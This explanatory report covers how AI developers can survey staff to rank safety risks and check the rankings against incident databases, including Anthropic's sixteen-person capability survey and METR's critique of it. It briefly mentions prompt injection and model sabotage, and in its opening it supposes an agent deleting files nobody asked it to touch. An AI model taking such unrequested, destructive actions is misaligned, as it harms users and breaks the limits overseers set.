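# Asking AI developers' staff to rank safety risks, and checking their rankings against recorded harm

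## What is compared, and the list of risks both sides need

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems face many safety risks. A chatbot may give wrong medical advice or repeat a stranger's personal details. A fraudster may use a voice model to impersonate a relative. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software, may delete files that nobody asked it to touch. No company can work equally hard on all of these risks, so it has to decide which come first. One way to inform that decision is to ask the staff how important each risk is. The importance a respondent assigns to a risk is its stated priority. Incidents, the recorded events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, are another source of evidence about which risks should come first.

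Comparing staff rankings with recorded harm requires a shared list of risks. If the survey has an item called "robustness" and the incident records describe injured warehouse workers, no statistic can show whether the two agree.

Who answers also matters. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models, while downstream developers build products on models that others trained. Researchers have also surveyed security practitioners and outside experts, but their answers are not a substitute for those of a frontier developer's employees. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks. In a Delphi study, respondents answer in several rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Only nine of the 272 experts reported working at a frontier AI company.

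### Why ask the staff, and why check their answer

Developers need to rank risks because their money and engineers are limited. Saeri and colleagues cite two standards on this. Organisations that follow the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, have to triage because resources are finite and risks differ in severity. Those that follow ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. To do that, a company needs to know both the order of its risks and how far apart they are, such as whether the top risk deserves twice the effort of the next one or ten times. It therefore helps to express the answers as risk weights, which are each risk's share of total importance and add up to 1 across the list.

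Staff are an obvious group to ask because they see failures in testing that outsiders never hear of, and they will do much of the work that follows from the ranking. But people who build a system can be poor judges of what happens to it after release. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, starts from the premise that even well-meaning developers fail to imagine what can go wrong in deployment. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared a ranking by security practitioners with incident data. They say any such vote is biased towards whatever practitioners have read about lately and towards last year's list.

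*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collects 37,401 mentions of risk from the documentation that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. Malicious use made up 4% of these mentions, compared with more than 22% of the entries in the AI Incident Database. The difference gives an idea of how large a blind spot developers might have, and is a good reason to check for one, but it does not prove that they underrate misuse. Developers are not ranking risks when they fill in a documentation template, and they may leave out misuse because it depends on people they will never meet.

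The check compares perceived risk, which is how large respondents judge a risk to be, with realised risk, which is the harm that has occurred. Incident records show only part of that harm. Rao and colleagues take a similar distinction from the OECD, which uses "risk" for harm that might happen and "harm" for damage already done. A company would most like to know how much harm each risk will cause from now on if nobody does more about it, and neither perceived nor realised risk quite measures that. Staff can estimate it directly, but their estimates are biased. Past incidents are evidence about it, but the records have gaps. If everyone fears a risk and nobody has yet suffered from it, the fear may be mistaken, the safeguards may be working, or the harm may still be on its way, and a company cannot tell which from the comparison alone.

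### What an incident database holds

Each entry in the AI Incident Database, the best-known collection of AI incidents, briefly describes an event in which a deployed AI system did harm or came close to it, and links to news reports about the event. Anyone can submit a report, and volunteer editors review the submissions and group those about the same event. Rao and colleagues counted 869 incidents in January 2025, based on 4,406 media reports. In one, a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers. In another, an image search for "CEO" showed eleven rows of men before the first woman, a Barbie doll. The founders took aviation as their example, where US investigators index every accident by location, weather, aircraft and phase of flight so that others can learn from it. Researchers now use the collection as a benchmark for developers' concerns. *AI Failures in the Eyes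 of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) compares 874 entries from the database with the concerns of people who build software on other companies' models.

Public registers of software vulnerabilities, such as CVE, describe weaknesses found in code, and an entry need not involve a victim. Lambros and Wilson drew on such registers and on AIAAIC, a repository of AI-related harms and controversies. They remark that the registers read like engineering and AIAAIC reads like journalism. People who code incidents from news text often know who was hurt but seldom know the technical cause, which limits the kind of risk list they can use.

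### Four meanings of "priority"

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that a model reads contains instructions that hijack it. An engineer who calls it a priority may mean that such attacks are frequent (likelihood), that a single success would be disastrous (severity), that the company should put more people on the problem (urgency of further work), or that dealing with it is the engineer's own job (responsibility). A survey that asks only about "priority" mixes these meanings together, and there is no way to tell from the answers how many respondents meant each one.

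A risk that ranks high on likelihood can easily rank low on severity, and vice versa. A support chatbot might misquote the refund policy every day, costing a few pounds each time, whereas a model might never help anyone make a pathogen, but even one case would be unacceptable.

Urgency also depends on whether more effort would help. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel how tractable each risk was. They list this as a limitation of their study, because a catastrophic risk that nobody can mitigate may call for a different response from a moderate one that is easy to fix. Urgency falls as a problem gets more attention, so a grave risk that many people already work on may not be the best place to assign another engineer.

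The Delphi study defined responsibility as obligation (whether an actor should lead the effort), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (whether it contributes to the harm), but respondents gave a single score covering all three. Responsibility matters within a company because people discount what they see as another department's business. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers of AI agents at IBM and found them hesitant about mitigations they saw as outside their responsibilities.

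The Delphi study also ranked "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers people who trust or depend on AI systems more than they should. It came 8th when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by expected severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field more salient, or that they had worries the severity scale did not capture. Some of the gap may also arise because everyone answered the question about concern, while only those who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity. Still, a company would have put overreliance in the top third of its list if it had asked staff only what they were "concerned about", and near the bottom if it had asked about severity.

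Of the four meanings, only likelihood and severity have a counterpart in incident records. Incident counts are evidence of likelihood, and a coder can grade how bad each incident was. Nobody can tell from a news report whether the company should hire more people for a problem, or who is responsible for it. A survey meant for comparison should therefore have separate questions about likelihood and severity. It should also cover urgency and responsibility, because those answers can help explain any gap between the rankings and the records.

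### Causes or harms

Lists of AI risks mix causes, such as a flawed training dataset, with harms, such as a leaked medical record. This is less of a problem for a survey than for incident coding.

Lee and colleagues used the bow-tie diagram, which makes this difference visible. The developer writes a risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then adds the controls that act on each side. Engineers often start from the left. The risks that Rao and colleagues found in model documentation include "misclassification due to tokenization" and "context window saturation", both technical faults with no identified victim. Incident entries, which describe a particular use, a setting and somebody harmed, belong on the right. Causes and consequences often don't match one to one. For example, one developer noted that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which could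 lead to fraud, blackmail or no harm.

Harm-level items are better for the comparison because a coder can apply them without an investigation. The OWASP ranking that Lambros and Wilson examined lists mainly weaknesses in software built on large language models (LLMs), and 2,394 of their 6,639 labelled incidents, more than a third, fitted none of its entries. Some of those incidents involved no language model, so rewording the entries would not have made them fit. Others described a harm to society rather than the technical weakness that an entry required.

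A drawback of harm-level items is that a manager can assign a team to "tool permissions" more easily than to "leaked records". A separate field for the suspected cause links each harm to something a team can work on, without changing the ranking. Similarly, the second classification in MIT's AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from published frameworks, sorts risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether it was on purpose, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

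### Items that overlap

A deepfake video with a false political message fits three of OWASP's entries: Misinformation, Weaponized LLM Abuse and Cross-Modal Safety Bypass, which covers attacks through images, video or sound. Lambros and Wilson point out that whichever entry the classifier tends to choose gains incidents at the expense of the others. Their statistical model corrects for measured classification errors, but not for cases that the human reviewer also found hard to decide.

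The Delphi study had a similar pair, "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". An AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon belongs under both. The study's rule of thumb puts a harm under weapons if a human has to wield the AI, and under capabilities if it could equally come about through misuse, misalignment or accident. Respondents can apply this rule to future harms, but coders would struggle to apply it to past incidents, because each has already taken one of those routes. They would put nearly all misuse cases under weapons and leave the capabilities item almost empty, so its low incident count would result from the wording. A list used for both ranking and coding needs a rule that settles such cases from the facts of the event, and respondents and coders should see the same wording.

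### Time horizon and present safeguards

Incident records cover the past, while questions about risk are usually about the future. Saeri and colleagues asked about the next five years. They reasoned that a shorter horizon, such as three years, would tie experts too closely to current capabilities, and that ten or fifteen years would add much uncertainty without making the answers more useful. That is sensible for a forecast, but for a comparison with records it seems better to ask two questions, one about the past twelve months and one about the next few years. The first answer can be compared with incident records immediately. If the two answers differ, the respondent expects the future to differ from the past, and that shouldn't count as an error.

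Safeguards raise a similar problem. Every recorded incident got past the safeguards the operator had at the time, but a respondent may picture the hazard without any. The Delphi study used two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed that organisations and governments would continue existing practices and add no further AI-specific mitigations, while "pragmatic mitigations" assumed cost-effective extra efforts. Both keep existing controls, but business as usual matches an incident record more closely. The choice of scenario can change the ranking. With extra mitigations, the experts' estimate of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics, the race between AI developers, fell from about 17% to 7%, which put it below environmental harm at 12%. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.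 A company can be more exact by naming the safeguards it runs today.

### Why splitting an item raises its weight

Suppose a survey lists five risks, including "misuse", and a respondent rates each 4 out of 5 for importance. Dividing each rating by the total gives every risk a weight of 4/20, or 0.20. If the survey replaces "misuse" with fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks, and the respondent rates each of these 4 as well, the total rises to 28. Misuse now has a combined weight of 12/28, or 0.43, even though the respondent's opinion hasn't changed. To keep the weight at 0.20, the respondent would have to rate each part 1.33, but nothing about a five-point scale indicates that they should.

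Asking people to divide 100 points among the items helps somewhat, because points given to one part can't go to any other item, but it may not be enough. Suppose a respondent believes misuse should get 0.20 of the points, but starts from an even split over the seven items and adjusts only halfway towards that belief. Misuse would still get 0.31.

If a coder sorts ninety misuse incidents into three groups, the total is still ninety, so the incident-derived weight (a risk weight computed from recorded incidents) doesn't change for misuse as a whole. The split raises only the survey's weight, creating a gap between the two weights that comes entirely from the split. Splitting can also change ranks. An undivided item with ninety incidents outranks one with forty, but three items with thirty each all rank below it. Lambros and Wilson faced this problem when OWASP merged four narrow entries into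 broader ones. For incidents, they added the narrow entry's rate to the broader entry's rate. For votes, they gave the broader entry the better of the two ranks, since votes do not add up the way rates do.

The way a list divides risks can affect how accurate a respondent appears. In the MIT list, six of the 24 subdomains fall under socioeconomic and environmental harm and two under privacy and security. A respondent who thought all 24 equally important would give 25% to the first domain and about 8% to the second. Rao and colleagues found 4% of recorded incidents in the first and 8% in the second, so a respondent with no opinion would look badly wrong about socioeconomic harm and well informed about privacy. Using items of similar breadth reduces this problem. Asking respondents to weight the broad domains and then divide each domain's weight among its subdomains also helps, although the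 choice of domains can distort answers in the same way.

### Three lists to start from

A company need not write its list from nothing. Three existing ones differ a good deal in what they are for.

| List | Size | Purpose | Typical item |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 24 subdomains in seven domains | Bringing together the risks named in published frameworks | Harms, causes and background conditions, mixed |
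| IBM AI Risk Atlas | A graph of linked risks, from which a study takes a subset | Connecting risks to governance frameworks and mitigations | Risks of AI systems, including some specific to agents |
| OWASP candidate entries for 2026 | 20: ten from the previous list, six new, four folded into broader entries | Steering the defence of software built on language models | Mostly technical weaknesses |

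The MIT list has the widest coverage. It draws on 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, most of which fitted into its 24 subdomains. It is probably the best base for a frontier developer, with some pruning. "Governance failure" and "competitive dynamics" are conditions that allow harm, and a coder will rarely find an incident that consists of either. "AI welfare", the possible mistreatment of AI systems themselves, was difficult for the Delphi panel to rate because the severity scale had no place for harm to an AI. Such items can go into a separate question, outside the comparison. The subdomains also overlap in practice, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, although they elsewhere describe the taxonomy as mutually exclusive by design.

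IBM's atlas suits a product team that wants to find remedies for risks, but it is still worth checking the list with the people who will rank them. The developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed raised ten risks of agents, three of which the atlas did not fully cover: agents that violate their own policies, errors that compound from step to step, and delays that compound in the same way. To keep the task short, the interviewers had each developer rank five risks, drawn at random from those the developer had rated as relevant.

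OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, made its list for security practitioners, and entries such as "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" mean little to anyone else. The list is a reasonable choice for a security team's own exercise but too narrow for a company-wide one.

### Rewriting "privacy"

"Privacy" appears on many risk lists without further explanation. One respondent will think of a model that recites personal details from its training data, another of hackers stealing chat logs, and a third of governments using AI to watch people. The MIT definitions do not fully separate these. "Loss of privacy" covers systems that leak or infer personal information, and also the loss of confidential intellectual property. "AI security vulnerabilities" includes privacy breaches among its consequences. Surveillance falls under a third item, with disinformation. These boundaries affect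 the result, because Rao and colleagues found leaks of sensitive information in 7% of incidents and attacks on AI systems in 1%, while the two received equal space in the research literature.

A usable item has to name an event that a reader can recognise and count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), for which the researchers consulted 42 risk and safety professionals, has the similar aim of identifying clear, measurable types of incident and estimating how frequent and how severe they are. Rao and colleagues add that a description should state at least the situation and context in which the harm might occur. For privacy, the result could read as follows:

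> In the past twelve months, with the safeguards then in use, an AI system disclosed private information about an identifiable person to someone with no right to it. This includes information the system memorised in training, took from another user's session, fetched with a tool or correctly inferred, whether or not an attacker provoked the disclosure. It excludes trade secrets, the deliberate use of AI for surveillance, and break-ins to ordinary databases in which AI played no part.

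This is a harm-level item, so it covers both an attacker who tricks a chatbot into revealing a customer's address and a bug that shows the address by accident. The cause goes in a separate field. Severity can follow the privacy column of the Delphi study's scale, where a breach of identifiable data is "minor" if it affects up to 1,000 people, "substantial" up to a million and "severe" above that. Respondents and coders would use the same severity levels.

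The words "an AI system" don't specify whose system it is. Employees will tend to think of their own company's products, while a public database covers every company's, so the item should say "any company's" or "ours" to match the records used in the comparison. Read strictly, the item also includes the case where a researcher gets a model to recite a real phone number and reports this only to the developer, though few respondents will have that in mind. A sensible rule is to code this case as a near miss and exclude it from the count of harms.

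A trial run will turn up more such cases. Saeri and colleagues had six experts think aloud while completing the draft survey, then raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion every year. The trial should include a few employees and a few coders, since both will use the list. They can sort the same twenty incidents independently, and wherever they disagree, the item's description needs another line.

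## Choosing respondents and getting candid answers

The easiest way for a company to recruit respondents is to post an open invitation on its chat system, but most of the people who reply will already care about the subject. It is better to sort the staff directory by role, draw a random sample within each role and invite those people by name. The company then knows how many people it asked and how many did not reply. Downstream developers have no common directory, so anyone who surveys them has to recruit in other ways.

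### Which roles to ask

At a frontier developer, at least five groups see different parts of the problem.

| Group | What its members see | Possible slant |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Test results and attempts to break a model's safeguards | Many took the job because these risks already worried them |
| Capability researchers | What unreleased models can do | A high rank for some risks would slow their own work |
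| Product engineers | Failures that reach customers | Everyday faults may crowd out rare disasters |
| Security staff | Attacks on the company and its models | Harms without an attacker may get less attention |
| Policy staff | Complaints, lawsuits and the worries of regulators | Recent headlines may weigh heavily |

The right-hand column lists suspicions, which a company can check only if it separates its results by group. Every group also knows that a high rank for its own subject may bring it more money and colleagues.

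If the company pools the answers, the result depends on who replied. Suppose a developer employs 50 safety staff and 500 product engineers. Forty of the safety staff answer and give misuse an average weight of 0.30, while 100 engineers answer and give it 0.10. The plain average of the 140 answers is 0.16. Weighting each group by its headcount gives 0.12, and someone who thinks safety staff know more about misuse could argue for a figure well above either. The choice of weighting is a matter of judgment, so the company should report 0.30 and 0.10 side by side and compare each with the incident-derived weight, since one group may be much closer to the records than the other.

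There is some evidence that familiarity with AI ethics varies by role. For *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, including managers, requirements analysts, developers, testers, researchers and security or privacy specialists. In August and September 2024, they asked how familiar respondents were with principles of AI ethics, such as fairness and transparency, and what they did about risks. Product managers, requirements analysts and researchers generally reported more familiarity with most of the principles. Testers and security or privacy specialists reported less, except on data protection and the right to privacy.

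People in different roles also responded to risks differently. Managers wrote guidelines and arranged training, developers checked model outputs and looked for more representative training data, and testers looked for problems that affect vulnerable users. Security and privacy staff mostly kept to encryption and access control.

This survey gives a reason to expect that testers and managers would rank risks differently, but it can't show that they would, because it covered knowledge and practice. Someone who works on encryption may well rank a data leak above an unfair decision, and someone who has barely heard of a risk can only guess. A survey of priorities should therefore offer "don't know" as an answer for every risk, and the company should count those answers by role.

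The recruitment also limits what a frontier developer can learn from the 414 answers. Most surveys of this kind need a paid panel. Baldwin and colleagues used Prolific, which could filter people by industry but not by role. They recruited other participants through Reddit, LinkedIn, Hugging Face and similar sites, and none of the recruitment targeted frontier laboratories. Familiarity also varied with gender, region and employer size, and women generally reported more. If a company's policy team has more women than its infrastructure team, part of any gap between the two teams may be due to gender rather than their jobs.

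### When few people answer

Of the 450 people Baldwin and colleagues recruited on Prolific, 120 started the survey but did not finish it, even though those who finished earned an average of $12.58 an hour. Engineers close to a release deadline will probably drop out at a higher rate.

How much nonresponse matters depends on whether the people who didn't answer think differently from those who did. A company can't tell that from the answers it received, but it can calculate the range of possible results. Suppose it invites 100 capability researchers and 40 answer, of whom 30, or 75%, put cyberattacks among their top five risks. If none of the other 60 would have chosen cyberattacks, the true share is 30%, and if all of them would have, it is 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but the width of the range shows how much the 75% estimate depends on assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents.

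Sending more invitations does not narrow the range of possible results. A company that emails 2,000 people and hears from 300 has no answer from 85% of them. It would do better to draw 60 names at random, give those people work time to complete the survey, remind them twice and get 50 answers. The ten missing answers could then shift the result by at most 17 percentage points. Chance adds an error of about 12 points either way for a share near 75%, but that is a small drawback compared with the benefit of knowing whom the answers represent.

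Weighting by headcount corrects for a team that answered less often than the others, but not for differences within a team between people who answered and people who didn't. To detect such differences, the company can compare early replies with those that came only after a reminder, since late repliers may be more like the people who never replied. It can also send everyone who never replied a single question, such as which risk they would rank first.

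### Letters, testimonies and official answers

Good samples of frontier staff are scarce, so people often cite public statements instead. Employees of frontier AI companies began signing one such statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in the summer of 2026. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, according to the GitHub user akrolsmir's plain-text copy of the public list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

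These counts don't show what share of employees agree with the statement, because an employee who read it and disagreed is missing from the list, just like one who never saw it. Google employs far more people than Anthropic but has fewer signatories. Its staff may agree less, the link may have spread faster inside Anthropic, or signing may have felt safer there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders signed, so an Anthropic employee who signs is also agreeing with the company's leaders. The list includes recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers, which is appropriate for a petition but means the total doesn't represent technical opinion alone.

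On the list, 867 people gave their names. The other 267, almost a quarter, signed anonymously, even though senior executives had signed publicly. A survey that asks for names would probably lose some people like those who signed anonymously.

Recorded interviews have a similar problem. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026), a Reuters story, describes videos that Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, collected from current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In one, Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more. In another, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI says the laboratories are racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

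The project exists so that people who are worried about AI can address the public directly, so its participants' worry doesn't show how common that worry is among their colleagues. Some participants no longer work at a frontier developer. Geoffrey Irving is now at a non-profit, and Rosie Campbell left OpenAI in 2024. Nanda also signed "Pacing the Frontier", so adding the videos to the signatures would count him twice.

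Testimonies are most useful while a company is still writing its questionnaire. Palisade's participants said that the laboratories celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. A company can ask all its staff whether they agree. If many do, it has reason to doubt that people will speak freely in the rest of the survey.

A company's official answers can't replace staff opinion. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, sends them a questionnaire of 34 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing policies. Five of the nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. The experts who set the grades receive the answers, and engagement with the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators, so companies have good reason to answer carefully. Their answers are good evidence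 that a whistleblowing policy exists, but finding out whether staff would dare to use it requires asking them.

### Anthropic's survey of sixteen staff

One internal survey at Anthropic, a frontier developer, is unusually well documented because the company published the results and let an outside organisation see the questions. Respondents assessed what a model could do and did not rank risks, but they knew their employer had a stake in the answer. That will also be true when a company asks its staff about priorities.

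Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company, a threshold its safety policy calls AI R&D-4. If it could, Anthropic would have to publish an argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Automated tests no longer helped, because the model had passed most of them. The decision rested mainly on a survey of sixteen technical staff, according to Anthropic's system card, the document that reports the model's test results.

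Respondents had to say whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, assuming improvements to its tooling and scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and lets it act). The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of the models. This time Anthropic also recruited from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. It reasoned that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, though it acknowledged that people who have hardly used a model cannot judge it well. Respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. These estimates were lower than in previous surveys, but comparisons over time are difficult because the respondents had changed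 as well as the model.

Eleven of the sixteen respondents said a replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those last five directly. Several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help. According to the system card, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as 0 out of 16, though the system card also says some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold if it had powerful enough scaffolding.

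Anthropic reasonably asked people about answers that seemed to contradict each other, but it did not put the same questions to the eleven who had said no, some of whom may also have misread the question. Suppose five of the sixteen really believe the model qualifies, but three of them misread the question and answer no, while three of the other eleven misread it and answer yes. The first count is five, the correct total, because the mistakes cancel out. If the company then questions only the five who said yes, it correctly changes three answers to no and reports two, although five people believe the model qualifies.

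Anthropic called this decision more tenuous than for any previous model, and it prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as the threshold would have required. But it had not decided in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold, and expected only that a model at that level would get "many affirmative responses". A company should decide whether five out of sixteen, nearly a third, counts as "many" before it sees the answers.

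Anthropic later reported the survey result with less caution. In its Risk Report of February 2026, it wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and it listed this among its evidence that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

### What METR objected to

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, examined this part of the Risk Report at Anthropic's invitation. In May 2026, it published two versions of its assessment, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) draws on the survey questions, which Anthropic had not made public.

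One of the most serious criticisms was that a respondent who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same lowest option as one who put it at one in a thousand. Sixteen people who all thought the chance was 40% would have produced a unanimous result, even though nobody would call 40% "very low". Based on its own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, METR also doubted that staff can judge such things accurately, particularly for a model they have not used much.

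METR considered the framing a smaller problem. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is the stricter safety level under consideration. Staff read in the opening line that their answers were a main input to the decision on that level. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR suspected that the title and opening line would push people somewhat towards ruling ASL-4 out, though it did not think it wrong to state the survey's purpose. It also thought the table's heading could lead staff to understate what the model could do.

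METR also rated the selective follow-up as a minor issue. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these five cases, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It rated the sample of sixteen as a minor issue too, which seems lenient if the aim is to learn what Anthropic's researchers think in general. If the sixteen had been a random sample, five yeses would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 14% to 56%.

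The correspondence also showed that one of the five never directly said the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR said the phrase "none of the participants" was therefore inaccurate, and suggested saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. METR dropped the point from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

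METR recommended that future surveys offer an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage. It asked for more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of what access each person had to the model and for how long. It also wanted Anthropic to report evidence that does not depend on opinion, such as how quickly its algorithms are becoming more efficient.

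METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on several months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Without such evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the report. The survey's conclusion can therefore be right even though the survey does little to support it. METR's independence was also limited because Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Anthropic did not do so and made no redactions.

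Anthropic ran a similar survey for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, with 18 participants, hardly more than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 7 April, two weeks after METR sent its first list of objections and a week before METR sent a draft review. One participant thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and this time Anthropic included that answer in its published result.

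### Remedies and their costs

Staff at these companies have had reasons to be careful about what they say. OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep equity they had already earned. The Information reports that the company has since removed this policy. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A respondent who remembers these cases may not trust a form that goes straight to management.

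It helps to have an outside organisation run the survey, because the employer then never handles individual answers. But outsiders need to learn the company's vocabulary, and they may have to sign, as METR did, a confidentiality agreement that gives the company a say over what they publish. The contract should state before the survey starts that the results will be published whatever they are.

Even in an anonymous survey, somebody has to check that respondents work at the company. The company can give the outside organisation a list of staff addresses. Each person then receives a single-use link, and the system stores the answers separately from the record of who has used a link. The company sees only totals for groups of, say, ten or more. Without that minimum, a description such as "policy, London office, more than five years" may identify one person. The drawbacks are that small teams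 have to be left out of the results or combined with another team, and nobody can ask a respondent to explain an odd answer.

An organisation that surveys employees without their employer's help has no staff list. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an independent non-profit, is in this position. It developed its survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the study. The survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core questionnaire takes five minutes and an optional extension takes another ten. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer.

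AIWI plans to verify employment indirectly, by recruiting through channels that give some indication of who is responding, asking small questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and looking for contradictory responses. These checks may keep out pranksters, but someone who recently left the company could pass them. A cautious employee might also notice some tension between the survey page's promise of "no metadata collection" and the list of checks, which includes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey.

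AIWI does not appear to have published any results as of early October 2026. In June it was still inviting responses on its page and promising a report. The questions cover awareness of safety concerns, barriers to raising them, and what happens after someone does. The report is therefore unlikely to rank risks, but it could show how freely staff speak about risk, and so how far to trust a ranking they give.

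Neutral wording takes little effort. Anthropic could have titled its questionnaire "Survey on Opus 4.6" and asked people to enter a probability from 0 to 100%. The main drawback is that a company that rewords its questions can no longer compare the answers directly with last year's. It can get round this by giving a random half of the staff the old wording and the other half the new one, then comparing their answers to measure the effect of the change.

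Following up with everyone takes more time, and in an anonymous survey it has to happen inside the questionnaire. After answering, each respondent could see the definition again, along with any of their answers that seem to conflict, and could revise their answers. The company should publish the counts from before and after the revisions. In Anthropic's case, readers would then have seen how many people changed their answers in each direction.

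### List experiments

Some people will not admit certain things even on an anonymous form. A list experiment is a way of estimating how common a sensitive answer is without anyone having to give it. Suppose a company wants to know how many employees have kept quiet about a safety concern for fear of harming their careers. It divides the staff at random into two halves. The first half sees four harmless statements:

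- I changed teams in the past year.
- I spoke at an outside conference in the past year.
- I usually work from the office.
- I wrote some code this week.

Half of the respondents see four statements and say only how many are true of them, not which ones. The other half does the same with those four statements and a fifth: "I have kept quiet about a safety concern because raising it might harm my career."

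Suppose 200 people in the first half report 1.8 true statements on average and 200 in the second half report 2.1. The two halves should be alike except for the list they saw, so the fifth statement must account for the difference of 0.3. We can therefore estimate that 30% of the staff have kept quiet, without learning whether any particular person who answered "two" is one of them.

The method assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth statement doesn't change how they count the other four. It fails to protect anyone for whom all five statements are true, because answering "five" reveals that every statement applies to them. A good list therefore contains statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

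The greatest drawback is lower precision, because the harmless statements add random variation unrelated to the question. If individual counts typically differ from the average by about one, the estimate of 30% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. A direct question to the same 400 people would have a margin of under 5 points, but it would miss everyone who lied.

A list experiment suits one or two yes-or-no questions put to a whole company. It cannot produce a ranking of twenty risks, and there will rarely be enough respondents to report its results by role. With sixteen respondents, eight in each half, the margin of error would be almost 100 percentage points.

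## Turning ratings, rankings and comparisons into weights

A company can ask its respondents to rate each risk, rank them all, pick a few, compare them in pairs or small sets, or divide points among them. Each format can produce risk weights, but the same person may give a risk 38% of the total weight in one format and 65% in another.

### Importance ratings

Most surveys use a scale of about five points, from "not important" to "very important". Gao and colleagues, for example, used ratings in their survey of downstream developers. The respondent answers one question per risk and can rate even 24 risks in a few minutes. Dividing each rating by the sum of that person's ratings gives the weights.

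Suppose an engineer thinks fraud is by far the most important of three risks, with leaks of private information some way ahead of bad medical advice. She considers all three serious, so she rates them 5, 4 and 4. Dividing each rating by their total of 13 gives weights of 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. Fraud's lead is now much smaller, and the difference between leaks and medical advice has disappeared. She could not rate fraud above 5, and rating the others 1 or 2 would have meant that they hardly matter.

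Risks are usually listed because somebody considers them serious, so most ratings will fall between 3 and 5. The top risk then has at most 1.67 times the weight of the bottom one. In incident records, the most common risk may have a hundred times as many entries as the rarest. A company that compares the two sets of weights will conclude that its staff underrate the common risks, whatever the staff believe.

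The weights also depend on how the company numbers the scale, and the engineer's answers don't show which numbering is right. If the company codes the same five answer options from 0 to 4, her weights become 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. If it codes the middle option as zero, they become 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

People use scales in different ways, too. Quirk's, a trade magazine for market researchers, warns that respondents tend to agree with everything or tick the same column all the way down, and that habits vary between cultures. One person's ratings can also change over time. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowd workers to rate how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were on a nine-point scale, and showed 180 of the terms twice, minutes to days apart. In 37% of cases the same worker gave a different rating the second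 time, and those ratings differed by 1.27 points on average.

### Ranking the whole list

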